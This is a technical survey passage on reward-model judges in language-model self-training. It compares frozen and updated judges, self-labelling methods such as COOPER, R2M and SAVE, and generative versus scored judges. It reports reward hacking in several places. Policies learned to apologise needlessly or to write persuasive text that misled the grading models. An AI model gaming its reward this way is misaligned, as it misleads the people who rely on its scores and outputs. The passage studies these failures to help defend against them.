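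The open-ended results also depend on model graders. Qwen3.6 27B graded AlpacaEval and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, while Gemma 4 31B graded both creative-writing tests. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as graders on 150 pairs designed to exploit preferences for length, formatting or tone. Without a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse. With a rubric, it ranged from 64% to 84%.

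Those pairs were chosen to be difficult, and J-Zero's benchmarks partly protect against the same biases. AlpacaEval corrects for length, Arena-Hard corrects for style on its hard prompts, and EQ-Bench uses a rubric. The same graders also scored every method in the comparison. But J-Zero trains its Solver on a judge's scores, so the Solver could learn features that model graders in general score highly, an advantage that R-Zero and G-Zero would not share. Having people blindly compare answers from the frozen-judge and updated-judge runs would show whether readers also notice the improvement.

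## Updating the judge while the policy is being trained

A judge learns from an earlier policy's responses, then scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Developers can freeze the judge, refit it occasionally or update it at every step. Freezing J-Zero's judge gave worse results than updating it, but updates can also do harm.

### Why a frozen judge becomes less reliable

Scoring judges often perform worse on unfamiliar prompts and formats, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the judge overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy then apologised more and more, until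 training collapsed.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a needless apology, and the judge overrates these by 2 points but otherwise scores all responses equally. With a penalty of β = 0.5 for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy under this judge multiplies the odds of an apology by e^(2/0.5) ≈ 55, so about 36% of its responses contain one. The share of random pairs with an apology in only one response rises from 2% before training, when the error barely affects the judge's accuracy, to 46% afterwards.

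More data from the starting policy may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the judge's average loss on pairs from policy π as L_π. With unlimited pairs from the starting policy π₁, training finds the judge J₁ that minimises L_π₁. But once the policy has become π_t, it needs the judge J_t that minimises L_πt, and by definition

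L_πt(J₁) ≥ L_πt(J_t).

The two sides are equal if some judge can match the true reward exactly, since that judge would be best for every policy. Otherwise, the judge will make errors somewhere, and training on the old pairs puts those errors on responses the old policy rarely generated.

How long a frozen judge remains useful varies. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained against a fixed preference model with 8 billion parameters started getting worse in the third pass through the data. Without a mechanism that reacts to drift, its win rate fell by 8.1 points between the second and fifth passes. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the decline began earlier.

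### Why a changing judge can mislead the policy

A policy takes many steps to learn what a judge rewards, and some of those steps are wasted if the judge's scores change in the meantime. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned correction to the reward, computed from a language model's representation of the text. When that model was the policy being trained instead of a frozen model, the correction's variance over 1,000 steps was 0.087 instead of 0.002, and the final win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 87.1% instead of 90.8%.

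The judge and policy can also interfere with each other when they share parameters. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes training both through the same small set of added parameters. The model solved more of its training problems but did worse on HumanEval, a separate coding test. The average length of its training sequences fell from 185 tokens to 95 in five iterations. Stronger penalties for moving away from the original model did not prevent the drift.

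Giving the two models separate parameters removes this interference, but bad labels can still make them drift in the same direction. If the judge labels its own pairs and overrates apologies, a policy that apologises more will produce more pairs that the judge labels wrongly and then trains on. Where the labels come from therefore matters more than how often the judge is updated. The four methods below are ordered from most to least outside information used.

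### Fresh choices after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside label for every pair that trains the judge. The labels come from a simulated human, which is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices. It scores both responses and chooses between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the judge starts from the same network with a new scalar head.

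The researchers compared three schedules:

- **Offline:** The starting policy writes all the pairs, the judge trains on them, and the policy then trains against the frozen judge.
- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches of 64 pairs, a judge trains from its original parameters on all the pairs so far, and a policy trains from the starting policy. The new policy writes the next 400 batches.
- **Online:** The judge and policy both take small steps after every batch.

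In the online version, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated human compares two randomly chosen responses to each prompt. The judge takes one step on the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy then trains on the compared pairs and on the responses that the updated judge scores highest and lowest, including responses to another 64 unlabeled prompts.

For response y compared with y′, the policy's parameters move in the direction

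(σ(J(x, y) − J(x, y′)) − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(y | x),

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters. Each pair appears in both orders. If the judge gives y a 70% chance of winning and ε = 0, the update raises the log-probability of y with a weight of 0.2 and lowers that of y′ with the same weight.

Earlier online methods in effect used ε = 0. In the researchers' tests, such training improved the policy for a while, but then the policy collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced a weaker policy. A small positive ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, avoided the collapse at the normal learning rate. With ε = 0.05, for example, the weights in the 70% case become +0.25 and −0.15.

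The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works, but one reason may be that the policy samples only from the five most likely tokens at each position. If Z is the total probability of those tokens, then adding ε to every weight moves the parameters along ε·∇log Z, on average over randomly sampled responses, which shifts probability towards those five tokens. Without the nudge, probability could shift to rare tokens that the policy never samples and the judge never scores. If the policy sampled from all tokens, Z would always be 1 and the nudge would average to zero.

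The most efficient version also selects which pairs to label. The judge has 100 extra small heads, and the simulated human labels the pair on which the heads' predictions disagree most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, they disagreed most on "positive" against "Neutral" and least on "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched offline training with 200,000. That tenfold reduction in choices comes from combining online updating with pair selection, although online updating without selection also clearly beat the offline schedule. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at one million choices. The simulated human that supplied the labels also graded the final policies, so the experiment does not show whether real people would prefer them.

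### Known answers and a program

*COOPER* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses known answers to maths problems instead of simulated choices. Its judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores each response given the problem and the reference answer. The policy generates 16 responses to each problem and trains on the judge's scores with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which standardises the scores within each group of 16. The judge then takes a step on the Bradley–Terry loss, using one pair per problem.

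The chosen response is written by the policy and marked as correct by Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers. A copy of the starting policy then makes the rejected response by rewriting the chosen one to end in a wrong answer, so the error is deliberate rather than the policy's own mistake. If Math-Verify still marks the answer as correct, the copy tries again.

The labels for chosen responses are reliable. On VerifyBench, a set of responses with known labels, 345 of the 360 responses that Math-Verify marked as correct were correct (96%). Math-Verify is less reliable when it marks a response as wrong. Only 534 of the 738 responses it marked as wrong were wrong (72%), because it rejects correct answers in formats it cannot parse. Hong and colleagues also rely on the program's precision to check the rejected responses, which their figures do not support. The error rate for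 rejected responses in training is probably below 28%, since the rewriting model is meant to introduce an error and starts from an answer that Math-Verify can parse.

The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen judge | 29.17% | 24.80% |
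| Cooper's updated judge | 58.02% | 42.69% |

The paper gives an average of 38.91% for the frozen judge with Qwen, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%. Around step 120, the frozen judge's average score jumped to nearly 1 while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated judge, the average score stayed near 0.5.

The updates barely changed the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which started at 89.4% and stayed around 89.7% throughout training. The frozen judge had almost the same accuracy and still failed badly, so the difference must lie in responses that the benchmark does not contain. The rewriting may help because it preserves much of the original response's style. If the policy adopts a phrase that the judge overrates, the phrase can appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the judge cannot use it to tell them apart.

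Cooper is good evidence that updating the judge on well-labelled data can prevent a collapse, but it scored only about half a point higher than Math-Verify alone. It also needs a reference answer for each problem, so it cannot train a judge for work that has none, such as poems.

### The policy's hidden states

R2M, from Huang and colleagues, uses no new labels or reference answers. It starts from the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge as J-Zero. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the ones the judge itself scores highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected responses.

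R2M also gives the judge an extra input, the hidden states that the policy computes at each token of the response. An attention layer combines them into one list of numbers, Ĥ, giving more weight to the states most relevant to the judge's own final hidden state, H. The scalar head then reads

ω·H + (1 − ω)·Ĥ.

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy. Each judge update changes only the attention layer and the scalar head.

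The loss is 0.7 times the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.3 times a group-entropy term. For the second term, the software standardises the eight scores and converts them into shares p₁, …, p₈ that add up to one, with higher scores getting larger shares. The entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j, which falls as one response stands out from the others. The researchers added the term because the policy's responses, and therefore their scores, become more alike late in training.

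They argue that the term amplifies real differences in quality rather than noise. But standardising the scores removes the size of the differences between them. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same entropy as scores of 1, 2 and 3, so the term is the same for a trivial gap as for a large one.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B.

| Judge | Win rate |
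|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% |
| Scalar head updated on the judge's own labels | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without the Bradley–Terry loss | 31.5% |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The judge's accuracy on 1,024 labelled test pairs also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The result with random noise suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. They are another model's representation of the same text and may include features that the judge's own representation misses, but they don't provide new judgments of quality. The labels still come from the judge's own ranking, so any correction has to generalize from pairs that it already ranks correctly.

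*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately tested R2M with a 3-billion-parameter judge and found smaller gains. R2M raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 3.1 in the original paper, and by 0.3 points for Qwen3 4B. The two papers used different judges and evaluation set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Comparing responses with an expected score

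Wang and colleagues also tested plain self-labelling. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses and trained the judge on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 76.0% before training and 76.0% or 76.1% afterwards, depending on the policy.

Their own method, SAVE, adds a second head to the judge. This head predicts V(x), the average score of the current policy's responses to prompt x. Responses that score above this anchor count as positive and those below it as negative. With one of each, the loss is

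−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − V(x)) − log σ(V(x) − J(x, y⁻)).

This loss is the sum of two Bradley–Terry losses, each comparing a response with the anchor instead of with the other response. When there are several positive responses, the loss also pulls their scores together. The value head trains separately to match the group's average score.

A filter removes responses that score close to the anchor, V(x). At first, a response must score at least ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points above or below V(x) to be kept, but this threshold falls to zero halfway through the 320 training steps. SAVE skips any prompt whose remaining responses are all on the same side of V(x).

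| Judge's training | Accuracy with Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy with Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None after the original training | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Group's actual average as the anchor | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The gains are small. With Qwen2.5 3B, other learning rates, group sizes and initial thresholds gave 76.4% to 76.6%, hardly better than more training on fixed pairs.

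In one example from the paper, a prompt asks for the topic of a passage, and two of the responses are "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, but the judge scores them 7.469 and 7.719. Plain self-labelling would treat the second as better and widen the gap. SAVE avoids this by comparing each score with an anchor, here 5.375. Both scores are above it, so neither response counts as negative.

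But this works only because the anchor is inaccurate. If these were the highest and lowest scores in the group, as the comparison with plain self-labelling implies, the group's average was between 7.469 and 7.719. An anchor that matched the average would have fallen between the two scores, and once the threshold had dropped to zero, SAVE would have pushed them apart too. This may also explain why using the group's actual average did so badly. Unless all the scores are equal, some are above the average and some below it, even if the responses are equally good.

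A learned anchor also reflects other prompts, so every score in an unusually good group can be above it. This comparison with the anchor is the main thing SAVE adds to the judge's ranking within a group. The anchor is learned from the judge's scores, so the comparison is not an independent judgement of quality.

Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps the judge by finding responses that the judge scores wrongly. Their proof assumes that each policy update increases the judge's average squared error. Even if that assumption holds, SAVE cannot correct an overrated response just because the policy writes it. If the response's score is above the anchor, the loss tends to raise it further.

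### Choosing an update schedule

Developers can update the judge more often when the labels are more reliable. With fresh outside labels, frequent updates help, and Asghari and colleagues state that the periodic schedule works better at shorter intervals. With self-labels, each update can reinforce existing errors, so there is less reason to update often. A frozen judge can be adequate for a while, as Cooper's was for about 120 steps, and J-Zero's performed about as well as the updated version for three iterations. Developers can start with a frozen judge, regularly label a small sample of the current policy's responses, and update the judge when its accuracy on these samples falls.

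Updates should be small unless the labels are very accurate. SAVE trains the main part of its judge at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the policy's. A rate ten times higher reduced average accuracy from 76.7% to 76.4%. J-Zero limits each update to eight steps. If the new pairs have outside labels, developers can set some aside and stop the update when the judge's loss on those pairs no longer falls.

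Restarting from the original judge prevents errors from accumulating in its parameters over many updates, but it takes more compute. Over eight rounds of the periodic schedule, the restarted judge trains on one block of data, then two, and so on up to eight, for a total of 36 blocks, whereas continuing from the latest judge requires only eight. A reasonable compromise is to make small updates to the current judge and occasionally refit the original on all the stored pairs. Refitting does not remove errors from labels that a later judge supplied, so developers should store the source of every label and leave out the doubtful ones.

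Restarting the policy can also help. When Wang and colleagues trained a fresh Qwen3 4B policy with SAVE's finished judge, its length-corrected win rate was 54.2%, compared with 53.3% when the policy and judge trained together and 51.7% with the original judge. The fresh policy had a better judge from its first step, and the way it scored responses did not change during training.

Old human pairs help the judge retain what it already knows. The standard online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refits the judge in each round on every pair so far. If all rounds are the same size, the newest pairs make up only a tenth of the data after ten rounds, so they may need extra weight. Ackermann and colleagues instead weight each old pair by how much more likely the current policy is to write it:

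w = π_t(y⁺ | x)·π_t(y⁻ | x) / (π₁(y⁺ | x)·π₁(y⁻ | x)).

The probability of the human label does not depend on which policy wrote the responses, so it cancels out of each pair's weight, and the method needs no new labels. But the weights can become extreme. If the current policy gives each token of two 100-token responses a probability 5% higher than the earlier policy did, the pair's weight is 1.05^200 ≈ 17,000. A few such pairs can dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below one limits this but adds some bias.

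None of these experiments shows what share of old data is best. West-of-N used half human pairs, and Shi and colleagues found that Mutual-Taught's judge became slightly less accurate without pairs labelled by the original judge. Half is therefore a sensible starting point, and developers can adjust it by checking the judge's accuracy on both old human pairs and newly labelled responses.

### Keeping the score scale steady

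An update can change the size of the judge's scores without changing any ranking. This matters if training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, because scaling up the scores then has the same effect as lowering β. Suppose β is fixed at 1, the starting policy writes A and B equally often, and the judge scores them 2 and 1. If an update doubles the scores to 4 and 2, the best policy's share of A rises from 73% to 88% and its KL divergence rises from 0.11 to 0.33, although the judge's ranking of A and B is unchanged.

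GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do scores of 4 and 2, so the policy receives the same update. The KL penalty has to stay outside the standardised reward, because if the software subtracts it from the scores first, doubling the scores still changes the balance between them and the penalty. RLOO, the algorithm behind the R2M results in the table, subtracts the average score of the other responses but doesn't divide by the spread. It turns scores of 2 and 1 into 1 and −1, and scores of 4 and 2 into 2 and −2, so the scale still affects the policy's update.

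Adding the same number to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore fixes the level of the scores relative to a separate policy, and the result is the same whichever policy is used. A sudden shift can still disrupt algorithms that use a learned value function to predict the score. If all scores rise by 3 points, every response looks 3 points better than expected until the value function adjusts. The level also matters in Cooper, because Cooper passes the scores through the logistic function before standardising them. If all the scores rise far enough, the function's output is close to 1 for every response, and the spacing between responses changes.

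If the training algorithm does not standardise the judge's scores, developers should check the spread of the scores after every judge update. This is especially important with self-labelled Bradley–Terry training, which tends to widen the margins and so gradually weakens a fixed KL penalty. One method is to score a fixed set of responses, several per prompt, with both the old and new judges. If the average standard deviation within a prompt rises from 1.2 to 1.5, multiplying the new scores by 0.8 restores the old scale. Developers should reuse these responses for each check, because scores for new responses from the current policy may have a different spread for reasons unrelated to the judge.

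Standardising scores within each group makes this correction unnecessary but can amplify noise. Scores of 2.00 and 2.01 also become −1 and 1, so a difference that may be meaningless affects the policy as much as a large one. Developers can reduce this problem by skipping groups whose original scores are nearly equal.

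## Judges that write out a verdict instead of a score

A generative judge is a language model that assesses responses in words. It usually reads a prompt with two responses, writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". The verdict is ordinary text, so the model doesn't need a scalar head.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of judge. An answer-only judge gives its verdict at once, and the probability of the token "A" is used as the probability that response A is better. A reasoning judge writes its reasoning first, so developers sample several verdicts and count them. If 24 of 32 verdicts favour A, the probability is 75%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. Because either kind of judge reads both responses together, its preferences don't have to be transitive.

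In one example, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One response names two and the other names three. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the longer list for its detail, but after training as a judge it preferred the shorter one because the user had asked for two.

### Training on verdicts

A generative judge can learn from the same preference pairs as a judge that outputs scores. Developers sample several verdicts on each pair and compare each verdict with the pair's label.

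The simplest method is imitation, which fine-tunes the judge on its own correct verdicts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* improved a 70-billion-parameter judge this way, but imitation did little for smaller models. Mahan and colleagues' judge was 67.8% accurate on held-out pairs before imitation and 67.4% afterwards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the accuracy of a judge of short stories rose from 60.0% to 60.7%.

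Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*. A verdict such as "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs and, with the numbers swapped, for others. A model that imitates both versions may learn the phrasing without learning when each applies.

DPO also uses the incorrect verdicts. For each pair of responses, a correct verdict is the chosen text and an incorrect one is the rejected text. Ye and colleagues' method, Con-J, samples eight verdicts per pair. All eight may favour the same response, so the researchers also tell the model which response is better, once truthfully and once falsely, and have it write a matching verdict each time.

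The self-generated pairs in Con-J are therefore pairs of judgments rather than pairs of responses. The responses come from existing preference data, as do the labels that determine which verdict is correct. Con-J needs these labels just as a Bradley–Terry judge does.

### Why DPO is the same loss

Let q be the judging prompt, which contains the user's request and both responses, and let v be a verdict with its reasoning. Suppose each verdict has a reward J(q, v) and training uses the same KL penalty as before, with strength β and reference model π_ref. The best model is again

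π(v | q) = π_ref(v | q) · e^(J(q, v)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

J(q, v) = β · log(π(v | q) / π_ref(v | q)) + β · log Z(q).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of the rejected verdict v⁻ from that of the chosen verdict v⁺. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

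−log σ(β · log(π(v⁺ | q) / π_ref(v⁺ | q)) − β · log(π(v⁻ | q) / π_ref(v⁻ | q))).

DPO is thus the Bradley–Terry loss with the score replaced by β times the logarithm of a probability ratio. The same derivation applies when v is an ordinary response instead of a verdict. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the correct verdict and halved that of the incorrect one, the margin is 0.1 · ln 4 ≈ 0.14. The loss has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

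The properties of the Bradley–Terry loss carry over too. The gradient shrinks as the margin widens, and when the labels are noise-free, no finite margin minimises the loss. Ye and colleagues add a small imitation term to limit over-optimisation.

### Rewarding the correct verdict

Reinforcement learning gives a verdict a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Raychev and colleagues' story judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7%.

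However, a judge that guesses earns the reward half the time, because there are only two possible verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' written criticisms with those of human annotators. The criticism was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

They then added a reward for agreeing with the human criticism. The resulting judge's accuracy on seven benchmarks averages 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the extra reward. The paper reports the average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores. Hong and colleagues also trained on annotators' reasons and gained 2 to 9 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on subjective tasks. Self-generated pairs come without human reasons, so a self-training loop would have to get those reasons from elsewhere.

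### Comparisons on the same data

Mahan and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 61,000 pairs. On held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry judge, the answer-only judge and the reasoning judge trained with DPO all reached about 73% to 74% accuracy. On RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data, the reasoning judge reached 81.9% and the answer-only judge 78.9%, both ahead of the Bradley–Terry judge. The 81.9% comes from a majority vote over 32 verdicts. Voting apparently added 3.8 points, so a single verdict from the reasoning judge would have been about as accurate as one from the answer-only judge.

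The difference was larger when the training pairs were about mathematics, code and logic. The Bradley–Terry judge scored about 94% on held-out pairs, against 90.2% for the reasoning judge. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, the reasoning judge scored 87.2% and the Bradley–Terry judge did worse than chance. This suggests that the Bradley–Terry judge had learned a cue that tended to favor the worse answer in the new pairs.

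Con-J's advantage over a judge that outputs a score was smaller. Both started from Qwen2 7B Instruct and trained on the same human-labelled pairs. On creative writing, Con-J got 72.4% and the scoring judge got 69.4%, a statistically significant difference. The differences on maths (85.0% against 84.8%) and code (70.1% against 69.4%) were not significant.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on several subsets of their human-labelled data. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

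| Training data | RM-Bench, scored | RM-Bench, generative | RM-Bench chat only, scored | RM-Bench chat only, generative | JudgeBench, scored | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 78.5% | 82.7% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| English subsets | 79.9% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |

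The generative judges' gains on RM-Bench came from maths and code. They were no better on chat, and with the multilingual data they were 9 points worse there. The scoring judges started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but generative training failed with that model, so the researchers switched to a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. Some of the gain in maths and code may come from that earlier training.

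### Do scored judges learn only surface features?

Ye and colleagues argue that scoring judges tend to learn the biases in a preference dataset instead of what people value, and their experiments give this some support. They lengthened the preferred answers in a growing share of their maths training pairs, then tested the judges on pairs where the worse answer had been lengthened. Con-J was more accurate than the scoring judge when both had trained on biased data.

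Writing out reasons explains part of this robustness. When every training pair had the bias, Con-J was right on 58.7% of ordinary test pairs whose better answer was shorter, compared with 47.1% for a version that gave only a verdict. The model's earlier knowledge also helped. In a similar test with biased formatting, the model was already right before judge training on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J beat the scored judge.

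But generative judges can learn surface features too. A judge rewarded for matching the label gets the same reward whether its reasoning is sound or it relied on a lucky cue, and Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that this may lead judges to exploit spurious correlations. Con-J's written reasons also became less consistent with its verdicts as training continued, although both became more accurate. Suitable data can also matter more than the kind of judge. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the scored judge trained on multilingual HelpSteer3 data reached 80.0%, against 75.1% for its generative counterpart.

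### One model as policy and judge

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative judge on answers that a policy already produces during its own training. The policy writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program checks them against the known answer. The results determine the policy's reward, then serve as labels for training the same model on three more tasks: saying whether an answer is correct, picking the better of two answers, and repairing an incorrect one.

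With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that also reads images, the average score rose from 49.1% to 58.8% on seven maths benchmarks and from 42.0% to 54.1% on tests of judging. Training only the policy raised these averages to 55.2% and 50.0%.

SPARK's maths result of 58.8% appears to include a step in which the model judges and repairs its own answers before submitting them. The policy-only model reached 56.6% with that step, so that is the fairer figure to compare it with. The step lowered the average of the base model, which had none of this training, to 39.9% because the model often misjudged its own answers.

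Liu, Zang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a better judge improves the policy's training signal. However, the policy's reward always comes from the answer check, so the judge can help the policy only through their shared parameters. SPARK doesn't test whether a generative judge could supply the reward on tasks without known answers.

### Accurate verdicts and useful rewards

Raychev and colleagues used answer-only and reasoning judges to train policies that write stories. A "gold" judge with 32 billion parameters labelled the judges' training pairs and graded the finished policies. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

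In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training policies with judges that did not reason led to over-optimisation, as the training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's scores fell. Training with reasoning judges produced policies that the gold judge scored highly, provided the reasoning judges had first learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

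In both experiments, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge, which gave only verdicts in Raychev and colleagues' experiment and wrote long reasoning in Liu, Yu and colleagues'. Similar judges may share preferences, which could explain part of either result. When a different model compared the story policies on 80 prompts, it chose the one trained by an answer-only judge on 42, barely more than half.

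Neither experiment included a Bradley–Terry judge, and direct comparisons of scored and generative rewards are rare. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a small scoring model built on Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for one trained with a generative Qwen3 8B judge. Judging took 2.3 hours with the small model and 25 with the generative judge. GPT-4o had labelled the small model's training data and also graded the policies, which may have favoured the small model. In *SHE* (2025), on search results for online shopping, a generative reward led to a slightly higher classification score than a scored one, 77.66 against 77.31.

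### Costs side by side

| | Scored judge | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per judgment | About the cost of generating one token | Often hundreds of tokens if it reasons |
| Position bias | None, because it reads one response at a time | Possible whenever it compares two responses |
| Ties | No tie label in the standard loss | Can have "tie" as a verdict |
| Use as a reward | A graded number for every response | Pairwise verdicts need converting into scores |
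| Persuasive text | Policy can exploit features the judge overrates | The same, and the text can also influence the judge's reasoning |

Wang and colleagues estimate that their generative judges need over 100 times as much compute per judgment as their scored judges, before any voting. They consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, so they used the scored judges instead. Training with one of them raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy. *CAMEL* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the judge reasons at length only when its confidence in a quick verdict is low.

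Comparing answers in pairs also adds to the compute needed. J-Zero's scored judge needs 9,600 passes per iteration, one for each answer. Comparing every pair of the five answers to each task, in both orders, would take 38,400 verdicts. A tournament needs fewer comparisons, and Wang, Wang and colleagues used one to turn verdicts into scores.

Judging each pair in both orders reveals position bias but does not remove it from the judge. Raychev and colleagues discarded pairs whose two verdicts conflicted. They also tried to train for consistency by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was usually right in both orders. The bonus had almost no effect because GRPO's standardisation cancels it.

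Contradictory verdicts can also indicate a tie, which is useful because self-generated pairs are often near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues excluded tied pairs when training their judges that output scores.

A generative judge can write a score for each response instead of comparing responses in pairs. *CE-RM* (2026) uses these scores directly as the reward for GRPO. Whole-number scores are coarse, so several responses to a prompt may get the same one. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4.

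Persuasive text is harder to deal with. Liu, Yu and colleagues added instructions against responses written to win high scores, but their policies still learned to mislead the gold judge. Similar text also misled GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard. A policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model. Reasoning therefore did not protect the judges, and scoring the responses with a second language model did not reveal the problem.

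### Choosing a judge for a self-training loop

A judge that outputs a score is better when training the policy requires thousands of scores at every stage, especially for chat or writing, where the evidence for generative judges is weakest. A generative judge is more useful for fewer, harder judgments, such as finding an error in a proof or program.

Developers can also combine the two by having a generative judge label the pairs that a scored judge learns from with the Bradley–Terry loss. Labelling J-Zero's 512 training pairs per iteration in both orders would take 1,024 verdicts instead of 38,400. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers some support for labelling with a generative judge. The scored judge that J-Zero starts from did better on RewardBench 2 than the generative judge, Qwen3 235B. But models fine-tuned on the scored judge's labels became significantly worse in early tests, so the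 project used Qwen3's labels instead.

To justify replacing the scored judge entirely, an experiment would have to train both kinds of judge from the same language model, on the same self-generated pairs and with the same total compute, while the policy changes. People would also have to grade the resulting policies, since a model grader may be biased towards the judge most like it. The comparisons by Mahan, Ye and Wang and their colleagues used fixed preference data, and ConsistRM needed human labels to select its pairs.

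The generative judge would also have to learn from inaccurate labels. If 66% of the labels are correct, as in J-Zero's later role pairs, a judge that always picks the better response earns an average reward of 0.66, while one that guesses earns 0.50. That difference of 0.16 is about a third of the 0.50 difference there would be with perfect labels.

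## Checking whether the trained judge can be trusted

A low loss on pairs held out of training is some evidence that the judge has learned people's preferences, provided people labeled the pairs. If the training loop labeled them instead, the held-out pairs contain the same kinds of error as the training pairs, so a low loss may only mean that the judge has learned those errors.

Suppose 66% of the loop's labels are correct and the judge agrees with 95% of the labels on held-out pairs. Out of every 100 pairs, 34 have wrong labels, but the judge disagrees with only five. It therefore reproduces at least 29 of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy is at most 71%. A perfect judge would agree with only 66% of the labels, so its loss would usually be higher than this judge's.

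Useful checks therefore need information from outside the loop. The ones below start with the labels, since errors there affect everything that follows.

### Auditing the labels

For each type of pair, developers can draw about 200 examples at random from the latest round and hide the labels and the source of each response. People, or a model from outside the loop, then pick the better response in each pair. If a model does the picking, developers should run it on each pair in both orders and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

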